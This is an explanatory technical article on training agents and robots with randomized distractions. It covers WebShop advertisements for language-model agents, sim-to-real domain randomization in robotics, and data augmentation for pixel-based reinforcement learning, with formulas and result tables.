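# Training agents in environments with randomized distractions

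## What is a randomized distracting environment, and what should it teach?

Domain randomization is a method of training a machine-learning system on many random variations of its environment, so that the system can treat the real environment as one more variation. The method comes from robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a vision system on simulated tabletops with random textures and clutter, then used it on real ones. Researchers have since applied the method to language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read text from websites or software tools and choose what to do next. For these agents, much of the random variation consists of distractions, such as advertisements, irrelevant sentences or tools the task doesn't require.

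In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent receives a request, such as a small men's shirt under $30, then searches and clicks through text pages until it buys something. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on WebShop pages with unrelated advertisements added. A program generated each advertisement by filling a template with one of 20 promotional phrases, such as "selling fast", and one of 20 clothing categories, such as "soft sweaters", which gives 400 possible advertisements. The advertisements did not change the request, the available actions or the reward. Each attempt at a task had a 50% chance of receiving the extra text, because too much of it made the tasks too hard to learn.

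Randomizing a distraction's position is meant to keep an agent from using it as a shortcut. Suppose that in an unvaried store the right product happens to be beside the banner nine times in ten. An agent that clicks whatever is next to the banner succeeds on 90% of requests without reading any of them, so training will reinforce that habit over carefully reading product descriptions, which succeeds 80% of the time. If the banner instead moves at random among ten products, clicking next to it succeeds 10% of the time and careful reading still succeeds 80% of the time, so training reinforces careful reading.

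### The training objective

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. In a language-model agent, the model is the policy, so changing the model's internal numbers changes the rule. An observation is what the agent can read at one step, which here is the text of a page, including the advertisement. The observation doesn't include the full state of the world. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which describes tool-using agents in these terms, places the user's real intent and the health of the servers in a hidden state that the agent never sees directly. A reward is a number that scores what the agent did. In WebShop, Liu and colleagues gave 10 for success, 0 for failure and a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action.

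In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer shows the model recorded examples of good behaviour and adjusts it to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the trainer makes the actions in high-reward rollouts more likely. Liu and colleagues ran eight rollouts per request and compared each rollout's reward with the average for all eight. If five rollouts end with the right shirt and three follow an advertisement instead, the update makes the actions in those five more likely.

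The choice between supervised and reinforcement training seems to matter for robustness. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model trained each way. Without disturbances, their success rates were close (60% for the supervised version and 64% for the reinforcement-trained one), but with disturbances they fell to 27% and 40%. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that both kinds of agent did worse when queries, tools or observations differed from those in training.

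Domain randomization changes what the trainer maximizes. In the notation of Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, slightly simplified, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\theta,\xi)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\right]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

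- $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action there, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for that action.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. $T$ is the number of steps. The sum is therefore the total discounted reward of one rollout.
- $\tau$ is the rollout itself, the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. The inner $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the rollouts that can occur, because the policy and the environment may both involve chance.
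- $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers of the policy.
- $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) stands for the parameters of the environment. For a robot these might be friction and lighting. For the shopping agent they are the wording, number and placement of the advertisements.
- $p(\xi)$ is the distribution from which the trainer draws those parameters, and the outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the draws.

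Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes one $\xi$ and finds a policy that does well there, so it has no outer average over $\xi$. In robotics, the reward can also depend on $\xi$. A pure distractor, such as the advertisement, changes only what the agent reads, not the reward.

The trainer has to choose $p(\xi)$ by guessing what the agent will meet later. Trainers most commonly sample uniformly over a range, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020). A wider range covers more of the possible mismatches with reality, but *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it also makes the learning problem harder and may make the policy over-cautious. The objective is also an average, so rare failures barely lower it. A policy that fails whenever it meets one particular advertisement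 in fifty loses only about 2% of its return.

### Distractors, perturbations and families

A distractor is anything the agent perceives that does not change which action is correct but may change what the agent does. A perturbation is any deliberate change to the environment, including distractors and faults such as a tool call that fails or returns truncated output. The perturbations useful for training are answer-preserving, meaning they leave the correct action known so that the trainer can still compute a reward. The COVERT system of *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds distractor tools and erroneous tool outputs to tasks while keeping the information needed to compute the reward.

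A distractor family is the set of all distractors or perturbations that one generating procedure can produce. The 400 WebShop advertisements form one family, while pop-up windows would form another and decoy tools a third. The boundaries between families are partly conventional. Zhou and colleagues sort 22 types of perturbation into four groups. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve families by combining four places where information can go wrong (the user's request, written procedures, earlier context, tool descriptions) with three ways it can go wrong (missing, redundant, incorrect). Only the redundant type, which adds irrelevant content without changing the solution, is a distractor in the strict sense.

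Current models are still vulnerable to these distractions, though unevenly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) found that the older GPT-4o often clicked misleading pop-ups, while GPT-5.1 held up well against both pop-ups and banners, so a plain banner is now a mild test. But all ten frontier models that Xu and colleagues tested scored lower under their twelve families, losing on average 22% of the clean score on professional office tasks and 26% on multi-step tool workflows. On the office tasks, redundant information lowered scores more than missing or incorrect information did in the five models with a full breakdown.

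### Two ways a distractor does harm

A distractor can serve as a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but has no lasting connection with it. The banner beside the right shirt is an example. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) names the resulting failure, in which the agent ties reward to features of the observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works, and fails when those features change. The paper also proves that a gap between training and test performance must appear for a simple linear control problem with standard training by gradient descent. Such a distractor misleads the agent because relying on it earned reward during training.

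A distractor may also add load by making the relevant information harder to find, even if the agent was never rewarded for attending to the distractor. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) kept a target problem fixed and surrounded it with other problems that the model was supposed to ignore. Making these problems more like the target, without changing their number, lowered accuracy in arithmetic and lowered it most in analogies, where each extra problem suggested a competing rule. Accuracy did not fall in a task about chains of facts, because the names in the question already identified the right chain.

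The arithmetic of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text, suggests why resemblance should matter so much. The model gives every piece of the text a score for how well it matches what the model is looking for, and the needed passage then receives the share

$$w=\frac{\exp(u)}{\exp(u)+\sum_{k}\exp(v_k)}$$

of the total weight. Here $u$ stands for the passage's own score, and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ stand for the scores of all the other words. A thousand words that each score 10 points lower leave the passage with about 96% of the weight. One near-copy with an equal score cuts it to 50%.

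In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) tested whether small open models could recall a code number from a long text. One model's accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% at up to 32,000 tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one) when the filler was neutral, but dropped to between 11% and 21% when the text included other statements in the same format as the needed one. Most of that loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same item. It is doubtful that these contradictions count as distractors, because a reader has no basis for choosing either code. Accuracy was at least 97% in shorter texts where the competing statements shared only the format.

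A longer context may do some harm by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models perform worse even when the added text contains little or nothing distracting. Yinuo Liu disputes part of that evidence on retrieval, but found that blank padding lowered one model's score on a general-knowledge test from 59% to 36%.

For agents that take actions, too, distractors are harder to resist when they are more relevant to the task. In *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of command-line agents, one model resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched the surrounding workspace, and 50% of those written to fit the task.

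Randomization should affect the two harms differently. It removes a spurious cue by breaking the link between the cue and the reward, but only for the features that the trainer varied. It can help with load only by giving the agent practice in finding the relevant part of a cluttered observation. That practice is probably more likely than the removal of specific cues to carry over to other kinds of clutter, though it may not carry over at all.

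### Three levels of generalization

The easiest test uses new draws from a trained family. An agent trained on some of the 400 advertisements is tested on others from the same template. A harder test uses a held-out family, which is one used only for testing. For example, an agent trained on advertisements is tested on decoy tools. Zhou and colleagues trained on altered text and tool lists and kept all runtime errors for the evaluation. A third test uses a new task or domain, as when the shopping agent has to find and move objects in ALFWorld, a simulated household where it acts through typed commands. Improvement on a family, task or domain that was not in training is called transfer. Some tests fall between these levels, such as one that shows an advertisement and a decoy tool together when the agent has seen each only separately.

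Success on new draws of the distractions is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything more general. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* about game levels that a program generates from random seeds. If training already uses the full range of levels, a test on new seeds shows little more than that the agent has not memorized particular levels. In the WebShop template, for example, every advertisement opens with the tag "AD", and some of the fake products carry a note that the customer cannot select them. A policy could learn to skip any line with such a label and pass every test on new draws without learning anything about relevance.

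That policy can get the same score as a better one, because environments where $p(\xi)$ is zero contribute nothing to $J(\theta)$. Two policies that behave alike on all the advertisements score the same even if one fails at the first pop-up. Which policy the model learns depends on its earlier training and on which rule is easier to learn.

Differences between tasks are a separate obstacle, because an agent can get much better at the task it trains on while getting worse at related ones. When Liu and colleagues trained an agent on WebShop without added distractors, its success rate there rose from 34% to 58%, but its success rate in ALFWorld fell from 26% to 11%.

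### A general skill or a set of filters?

Two hypotheses about what this training teaches make different predictions. The first is that the agent learns a general skill of working out which parts of an observation matter to the task and ignoring everything else, whatever form it takes. The second is that the agent learns a separate filter for each family of distractions, such as one reaction to the look of advertisements and another to the look of decoy tools.

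Distinguishing a general skill at ignoring distractions from a separate filter for each family requires testing on a held-out family, because both hypotheses predict success on new draws from a trained one. The test measures the robustness gap, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under perturbation, and compares it with the gap for an agent that had the same training without the distractors. Suppose that this control agent loses 30 points of accuracy to advertisements and 30 to decoy tools, and that training on advertisements cuts the first loss to 10. If the trained agent learned a general skill, its loss to decoy tools should also fall to somewhere near 10, whereas if it learned separate filters, that loss should stay near 30. A result of 22 would mean that part of what the agent learned is general, or that the two families share a feature that one filter can catch.

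The gap can mislead unless it is reported with clean accuracy. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random has a gap of about zero, because distractions can't make it perform much worse. A held-out family may also be similar to a trained one. Xu and colleagues checked whether their twelve families hurt the same models on the same tasks. They found only moderate correlations, which were stronger between families that disturbed the same source of information than between families that shared only a type of disturbance. They did not train on any of the families, so this does not directly test either hypothesis. But it suggests that, for an agent trained on irrelevant text in the user's request, a held-out family that also affects the request is an easier test than one that affects the tool descriptions.

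## How did robotics use random clutter to cross from simulation to reality?

A robot that learns by trial and error may need millions of attempts, which would take thousands of hours on a real machine and could break it. A simulator can run those attempts quickly and without damaging a robot. It can also label its images automatically, because the program that draws a scene already has the exact position of every object in it. But simulators never match reality exactly. Their images lack the richness and noise of real camera images, and their physics leaves out effects such as wear and slack in the gears. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap.

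A network trained on one unvaried simulation can come to depend on details that exist only there. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a vision network to estimate which way the cube was turned. Without randomization, its error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones, which is about what random guessing would give. With randomization, the error was 7° in simulation and 8° in reality.

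Engineers can also narrow the gap by making the simulator more accurate or by continuing the training on real data. Domain randomization needs neither.

### Finding an object on a cluttered table

The detectors that Tobin and colleagues built took a single webcam image and estimated the position of one object on a table. There was one detector for each of eight geometric shapes, such as a cone or a cube, and all the training images for the task came from a simulator. For every image, the simulator drew the following at random:

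- the number of distractor objects on the table, from 0 to 10, and their shapes
- the position of every object
- the textures of the objects, table, floor, background and robot, each a plain colour, a blend of two colours or a checker pattern
- the number of lights, with their positions, directions and highlights
- the camera's position within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, with small changes to its angle and field of view
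- the type and amount of noise in the image

Training adjusted the network to reduce the squared distance between its estimate and the true position. The target's colour changed from image to image, so the network could identify it only by its shape and size.

The researchers then tested the detectors on 480 photographs of real tables. The average error was within about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed one at a time and retrained on 20,000 images. The table gives the average error on real photographs, in centimetres.

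| Training | Target alone | With distractors | Target partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| No camera randomization | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Training without distractors hardly changed the error when the target stood alone, but quadrupled it in clutter. This was in effect an early test on a held-out family. The detector did not learn to ignore a second object even though the training still varied the textures, lights and camera. This is probably because a network that only ever sees one object on the table can succeed by finding any object, so it never has to tell the target from its neighbours.

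Detectors trained with distractors did work with some new ones. Tobin and colleagues trained another detector to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, then surrounded the real can with other groceries. The robot picked up the can in 9 of 10 trials. Printed packaging is clearly different from plain shapes, but ten trials are few, and the researchers did not run the same test on a detector trained without distractors.

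### Which kinds of variation mattered

Distractors made much less difference in a study of car detection. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find cars in street photographs. Their simulator placed randomly textured car models in front of random photographs and added "flying distractors", which were random shapes such as cones, spheres, trees and pedestrians. They scored the networks by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms.

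The full method scored 73.7 on real photographs. Removing the flying distractors lowered the score by only 1.1%, whereas fixing the lighting lowered it to 67.6 and removing the cars' random textures lowered it to 69.0. Training with distractors mattered much more in the tabletop experiment, perhaps because its targets were plain shapes among other plain shapes, whereas a car looks unlike most of the things around it.

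*Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Alghonaim and Johns, 2020) compared textures and distractors directly. Networks were trained to estimate the position and orientation of a simple object, using five sets of simulated images. The baseline had plain backgrounds in random colours. The other four added background photographs, random textures, random distractors, or both textures and distractors. All the training distractors were geometric shapes, but the 110 real test images for each target contained objects that were not in the training images, such as a cup, a book and a candle.

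Training with both textures and distractors gave the lowest errors. For estimating position, distractors alone helped more than textures alone. Photographs of clutter behind the target helped little and did not replace objects around it. The networks trained with these photographs were among the worst, along with the baseline.

The best networks generally coped with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, but they failed in very dark or very cluttered scenes and when a distractor had the same colour as the target. Alghonaim and Johns show examples of these failures but don't give a failure rate.

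The failure with colour probably comes from the training setup, which kept the target within 10% of its estimated real colour and so made colour a dependable way to find it. Tobin and colleagues gave the target random colours, and their detectors could find an object close to others of the same colour. The studies differ in other ways too, but this contrast is what one would expect if randomization removes only the spurious cues that the trainer varies.

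### Randomizing the physics

Changes in friction and weight alter the correct action, while changes in distractors and textures don't. A heavier object, for example, needs a harder push. A robot therefore has to work out the current physical conditions and adjust to them, because it can't learn to ignore them.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target while randomizing 95 physical parameters. The simulator chose new random values for most of them at the start of each attempt. Each link of the arm, for example, could weigh between a quarter and four times its normal weight. Some policies had a memory component called an LSTM, which carries a summary of past observations and actions from step to step. A policy can use this summary to infer, for instance, that the puck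 is sliding unusually easily.

On the real arm, the policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A policy trained with randomization but without memory succeeded in 67% of 12, and one with neither failed in all 10. Removing one kind of randomization from training sharply lowered the success rate of the policy with memory, to 25% without simulated sensor noise and 29% with a fixed time between actions. In the tabletop experiment, however, image noise had made almost no difference.

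The researchers also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction and changed its contact with the table. The success rate was 91%, about the same as before. Training had not included a packet of chips, although it had covered a fiftyfold range of friction.

### Letting the ranges widen by themselves

Peng and colleagues chose their ranges by hand. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice with a method they called automatic domain randomization. It gives each parameter a range with a lower end $\phi_i^L$ and an upper end $\phi_i^H$, and draws values uniformly between them. For the policy that moves the hand, training starts in a single environment, with both ends of each range at the value measured on the real robot. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

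1. Pick one parameter at random, and one end of its range.
2. Set the parameter to that end, draw all the others from their current ranges, and let the policy attempt the task.
3. Store the score. When enough scores have accumulated for that end, average them.
4. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the end outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the end inward.

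Between these checks, the policy practises on ordinary draws from the current ranges. The environment therefore becomes harder only as fast as the policy improves. The researchers summarized the width of the ranges by an entropy,

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. This is the average logarithm of the widths, so a higher value means more varied training.

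They first tested the method on turning a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 times. With manually chosen ranges, whose entropy was at most −0.35, the real hand averaged 2.7 turns in a row. With automatic ranges and the same training time, the entropy reached 0.13 and the hand managed 13.3 turns. A longer and larger run reached an entropy of 0.39 and 32 turns, though that policy also had more practice.

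For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the policy had to carry them out. In 10 trials of a sequence as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube, the best policy completed the whole sequence twice and at least half of it six times.

This policy also had an LSTM memory. Akkaya and colleagues argue that when the ranges are wide enough, a network can't memorize a separate solution for each environment and instead learns to identify the environment as it goes along. They trained a small second network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of an attempt but soon became more than 80% accurate. The policy also got faster within each attempt. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at about 4 seconds.

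The researchers then interfered with the policy partway through simulated attempts and averaged the results over 10,000 attempts. When they erased its memory, the next flip took longer, but flip times then came down again. Redrawing all the physical parameters had a similar effect, with more failures. Disabling a random finger joint caused a jump in failures, which gradually declined over the following flips. Even when a joint was disabled from the start, giving the policy the whole attempt to adjust, it never did as well as with an intact hand.

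In tests on the real hand, the researchers put a rubber glove on it, strapped fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy had not trained on any of these disturbances, but it still managed several rotations and flips under each. The researchers did not measure success rates, so it is unclear how much the policy's performance dropped. Some of the tests were also close to variations used in training. For example, a glove mainly changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and the training had randomized both friction and geometry.

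### Clutter in current robot models

Many current robot policies begin as a vision-language model, a network trained on large numbers of images and texts. Further training on recordings of robots turns it into a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers still use randomized scenes, even though random clutter might seem to add little when the original model has already seen so many objects and backgrounds. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) used training data that included 359,848 successful simulated recordings, with settings drawn from about 3,000 backgrounds and 1,000 table textures.

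Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTwin 2.0*, tested whether the benefit carries over to new tasks. Their simulator for two-armed robots randomizes clutter, background textures, lighting, table height and the wording of instructions. They trained two existing models, RDT and $\pi_0$, on 9,600 recordings from 32 tasks, once with clean scenes and once with randomized ones. They then gave each model 50 clean demonstrations of each new task and tested it in randomized scenes. RDT succeeded 14.6% of the time after clean training and 24.8% after randomized training. For $\pi_0$ the figures were 24.9% and 29.1%, but randomized training made it worse on two of the eight test tasks.

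Some resistance to disturbance therefore transferred from one set of tasks to another, even though the last stage of training had no disturbances. But the kinds of disturbance were the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that this resistance transfers to kinds not used in training.

On a real robot, Chen and colleagues compared a version of RDT trained on 10 clean real demonstrations with one also trained on 1,000 randomized simulated recordings. Against a familiar background, clutter lowered the first version's success rate from 29.5% to 14%, but the second's only from 43% to 41.5%. With clutter and an unfamiliar background, the first succeeded 9% of the time and the second 42%. The researchers didn't test a version trained with 1,000 clean simulated recordings, so part of the improvement may come from having more data. But the randomization seems to have helped, because the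 extra recordings added 33 percentage points with clutter and an unfamiliar background, and only 13.5 with neither.

Better models can also become more resistant to distractions without training on randomized scenes. When Chen and colleagues trained models only on clean demonstrations of 50 tasks, $\pi_0$ averaged 46% on clean tests and 16% on randomized ones. *Inline Memory Meets Reusable Skills* (2026) reports 55% on the randomized tests for 20 of those tasks, also after training on clean demonstrations. The choice of tasks may account for some of the difference.

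Most of these experiments randomize everything at once, which hides how much each part contributes. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the parts separately in more than 10,000 trials on real robots. They trained models entirely in simulation, then tested them with changed backgrounds, lighting, distractors, objects and positions. Varying the table height and camera position in training helped more than varying background textures or lighting. Changing the random scene at every step also worked better than keeping one scene for a whole attempt, which Jin and colleagues attribute to greater attention to the objects that matter. Reinforcement learning made the models more resistant to disturbances than supervised training alone, as Zhou and colleagues found for language-model agents.

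### Unseen objects, cameras and lighting

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, on which many models succeed about 95% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds 10,030 variants that change the camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout of objects. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official protocol allows training only on undisturbed demonstrations, so all seven kinds of change are held out of training.

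Changes in appearance often hurt performance less than changes in geometry. In the initial tests, $\pi_0$'s score fell from 94% to about 80% when the lighting or background changed, but to 16% with a different camera view and 7% with a different starting pose.

Adding unfamiliar distractor objects to the scene only slightly lowered the success of five of the models. Moving the target lowered it sharply, which suggests that the models had learned where the target usually was and reached for that place. A robot that does this will ignore most distractors without having learned which objects matter. Instructions also had little effect on the models' behavior. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original one. A policy can therefore have a small robustness gap and still be poor, much as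 Kirk and colleagues warned about policies that act at random.

Fei and colleagues then departed from the official protocol and trained one model on more than 20,000 recordings from their own system for generating varied scenes. The table shows the model's success rates, in per cent, before and after this training.

| What changed in the test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 55.6 | 92.8 | 37.2 |
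| Sensor noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 10.7 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 8.9 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 21.7 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 2.9 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 2.2 |
| All variants | 67.9 | 79.5 | 11.6 |

The gain is very large for new camera views, but performance had little room to improve for lighting and backgrounds. Because the researchers' own system generated the training scenes, these results mostly cover new examples of the kinds of variation used in training. They don't show, for instance, that training with new camera views helps with new objects.

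Suppose that one change leaves a robot with 80% of its normal successes and another leaves it with 75%. If the two acted independently, the robot would keep 60% when both occurred. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on a model trained without disturbances, with 2,000 trials per condition, and found that success was consistently lower than independent effects would predict. A model that copes with each change separately may therefore still fail when they occur together.

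Later models have raised the scores by other means. *ΔWAM* (2026) gives more weight in training to the prediction errors that bear on the robot's actions. It reached 87.8% over all variants and 96.2% with new starting poses, but only 60.9% with new camera views and 58.4% with new layouts. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses movements relative to a local frame that depends on what the robot observes, instead of a fixed frame for the whole scene. It reached 69.7% on camera views and 82.1% on layouts. Both models fell far short of the 92.8% on camera views that training directly on varied scenes had produced. But both did far better on starting poses than the model in the table, so changing the model or its training method seems to help with some weaknesses more than adding varied scenes does.

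Robots can train on varied views without a physics simulator. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) added still images of the same scene with different cameras, lighting and clutter to ordinary robot demonstrations. If $D$ is the distance between the network's internal descriptions of two images, training reduces $D^2$ when both show the same state of the scene. When they show different states, it reduces $\max(0,\,0.5-D^2)$, which pushes the descriptions apart until $D^2$ reaches 0.5. This trains the network to produce similar descriptions when only the camera or clutter changes, but different ones when an object has moved.

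On real robots, the method raised average success by about 40% over plain imitation when the camera, lighting or distractors changed. It also did 18% better than training on variations created by image-generating models, which made convincing new views at rotations of around 30° but failed at larger angles. The tests used unseen settings, but they again changed only the three things that training had varied.

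Robot policies remain seriously vulnerable to distractors that resemble the target. Chen and colleagues kept such objects out of their training scenes to avoid confusing the policy. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports that the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$, fell from 90% to 35% on a real robot when experimenters put a carrot next to the cucumber that the robot had to move, and extra flowers next to the flower that it had to hand over. Success was 60% under coloured, flickering light and 45% with a checkered tablecloth. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the experiment did not test whether training with look-alikes would have helped.

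## Do controllers that learn from pixels come to ignore unfamiliar backgrounds?

A controller trained by reinforcement learning from images receives only camera frames and a reward. Unlike the object detectors in the tabletop experiments, it has no labels showing where the important object is. In most simulated tasks the background never changes, so a controller can depend on it without losing reward in training.

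Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, measured the effect of unfamiliar backgrounds in CoinRun, a platform game where the player must reach a coin. They trained agents on one level and then changed only the style of the background. The success rate fell from 100% to 34.6%. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help, and agents trained with it succeeded 25.3% of the time on the changed backgrounds.

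### Natural video behind simulated tasks

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the black backgrounds of Atari games with videos of driving cars. They trained several standard algorithms with black, random noise and video backgrounds. In the four games where they compared all three, scores were generally highest with black and lowest with video. In Amidar, noise made little difference to two of the algorithms, but video lowered their scores drastically. This may be because video, like the game, contains coherent moving shapes, and noise doesn't. The experiment shows how hard it is to learn with a video background, but it doesn't test how well a controller copes with new videos, because the training and test videos came from the same set of 840.

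The researchers also put video under four simulated robots, and here the scores hardly fell. But when they replaced the whole image with random noise, two of the algorithms still learned equally good policies. These controllers had found movements that earned reward without using the image, so the small drop in their scores doesn't show that they had learned to ignore distractions.

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, built a more systematic test from six tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies to balance, swing or walk. They varied the background video, the colours of objects and the position of the camera, but left the physics alone. They first trained controllers without distractions. The best methods lost half their score at roughly these levels of disturbance:

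- a background blend with less than 10% video and the rest the original background
- camera angles up to 18° from the original, with some change in distance
- colour changes of up to 60% of the range of each colour channel

Training with the distractions helped with backgrounds and camera positions, but hardly at all with colours. Adding more training videos improved scores on unseen videos at first, but the scores then levelled off, so even new examples of a type of distraction used in training remained difficult.

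Combining the distractions did more damage than their separate effects would predict, a result Fei and colleagues later also found with robot arms. In one of the easier tests, a controller kept 84% of its score under camera changes, 93% under colour changes and 83% under background changes. If these effects were independent, it would have kept 65% under all three together, but it kept 33%. In a harder test with moving distractions, the methods scored barely higher than controllers whose camera pointed backwards.

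### Changing the images instead of the environment

Stone and colleagues changed the simulator. Data augmentation takes less work, because it alters copies of images that the controller has already collected. Three kinds of augmentation are common in this research.

**Random crops and shifts** move the picture by a few pixels. On the six undisturbed tasks, cropping raised one algorithm's average score from 265 to 836 out of 1,000. Cropping makes learning much faster but does little to help controllers cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

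**Random convolution** passes the image through a small filter layer with random settings, which changes colours and textures but mostly preserves shapes. Lee and colleagues redrew the settings at every training iteration and added a loss that penalizes differences between the network's internal descriptions of the original and filtered images. In CoinRun, success on unfamiliar backgrounds rose from 34.6% to 76.7% with the filters alone and to 78.1% with the added loss.

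**Random overlay** blends the image with an unrelated photograph. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, introduced it with the formula

$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,\varepsilon$$

where $o$ is the original image, $\varepsilon$ is a photograph from a collection of 1.8 million scenes, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The result looks like a double exposure.

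### Why strong augmentation destabilizes learning

Many of these controllers learn a Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The true total is unknown during training, so the algorithm adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

$$q=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar{Q}(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state as shown in the images, and $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the same network. Naive augmentation alters both $s$ and $s'$. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the estimated value of the next state is 40 under one random filter and 60 under another. The target is then 40.6 or 60.4, depending only on the filter. The network learns from these unstable targets, and its estimates are then used to compute new ones, so the errors can spread.

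Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, identify this problem and a related one. When the network can't fit the altered images well, they dominate its updates and spoil its estimates for unaltered images too. Their method, SVEA, computes the target $q$ from the unaltered next image and trains the network on both versions of the current one:

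$$L=\tfrac12\big(Q(s,a)-q\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(Q(s^{\text{aug}},a)-q\big)^2$$

The part of the controller that chooses actions trains only on unaltered images. It still benefits from the augmentation because it shares its image-processing layers (the encoder) with the Q-network.

Hansen and colleagues tested the parts of this method on a walking task with random convolution. The table gives average scores over five runs.

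| Training | Original scene | New colours |
|---|---|---|
| Random shifts only | 892 | 520 |
| Naive convolution | 560 | 569 |
| SVEA with altered targets | 872 | 605 |
| SVEA | 833 | 760 |

Training on both versions of the image was enough to restore performance in the original scene. Using unaltered targets didn't improve performance there any further. It seems to have helped with new colours, but those scores varied widely between runs.

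The choice of network also made a large difference. With random shifts only, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them by attention, scored 920 in the original scene but 94 with new colours. SVEA raised the score with new colours to 877.

SODA, the earlier method of Hansen and Wang, keeps strongly altered images out of reinforcement learning. It alternates between reinforcement learning on the original images and a separate task that trains only the encoder and two small added networks. In that task, a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces a description $z^\star$ of the original image, and the main network computes a prediction $\hat z$ of that description from the altered image. The loss is $\lVert\hat z-z^\star\rVert^2$, with both descriptions scaled to length 1. The encoder therefore learns to discard whatever the augmentation added.

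### Does an augmentation help most with the changes it resembles?

Hansen and Wang also created the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. Controllers train in one fixed scene, then are tested with random colours, "easy" videos that replace only the sky, or "hard" videos that replace the floor as well. The table shows the scores that Hansen and colleagues reported in 2021, averaged over five tasks. Later methods have scored higher, but these results still allow a direct comparison of the two strong augmentations.

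| Training | New colours | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts only | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| SODA with convolution | 850 | 583 | – |
| SODA with overlay | 826 | 810 | 442 |
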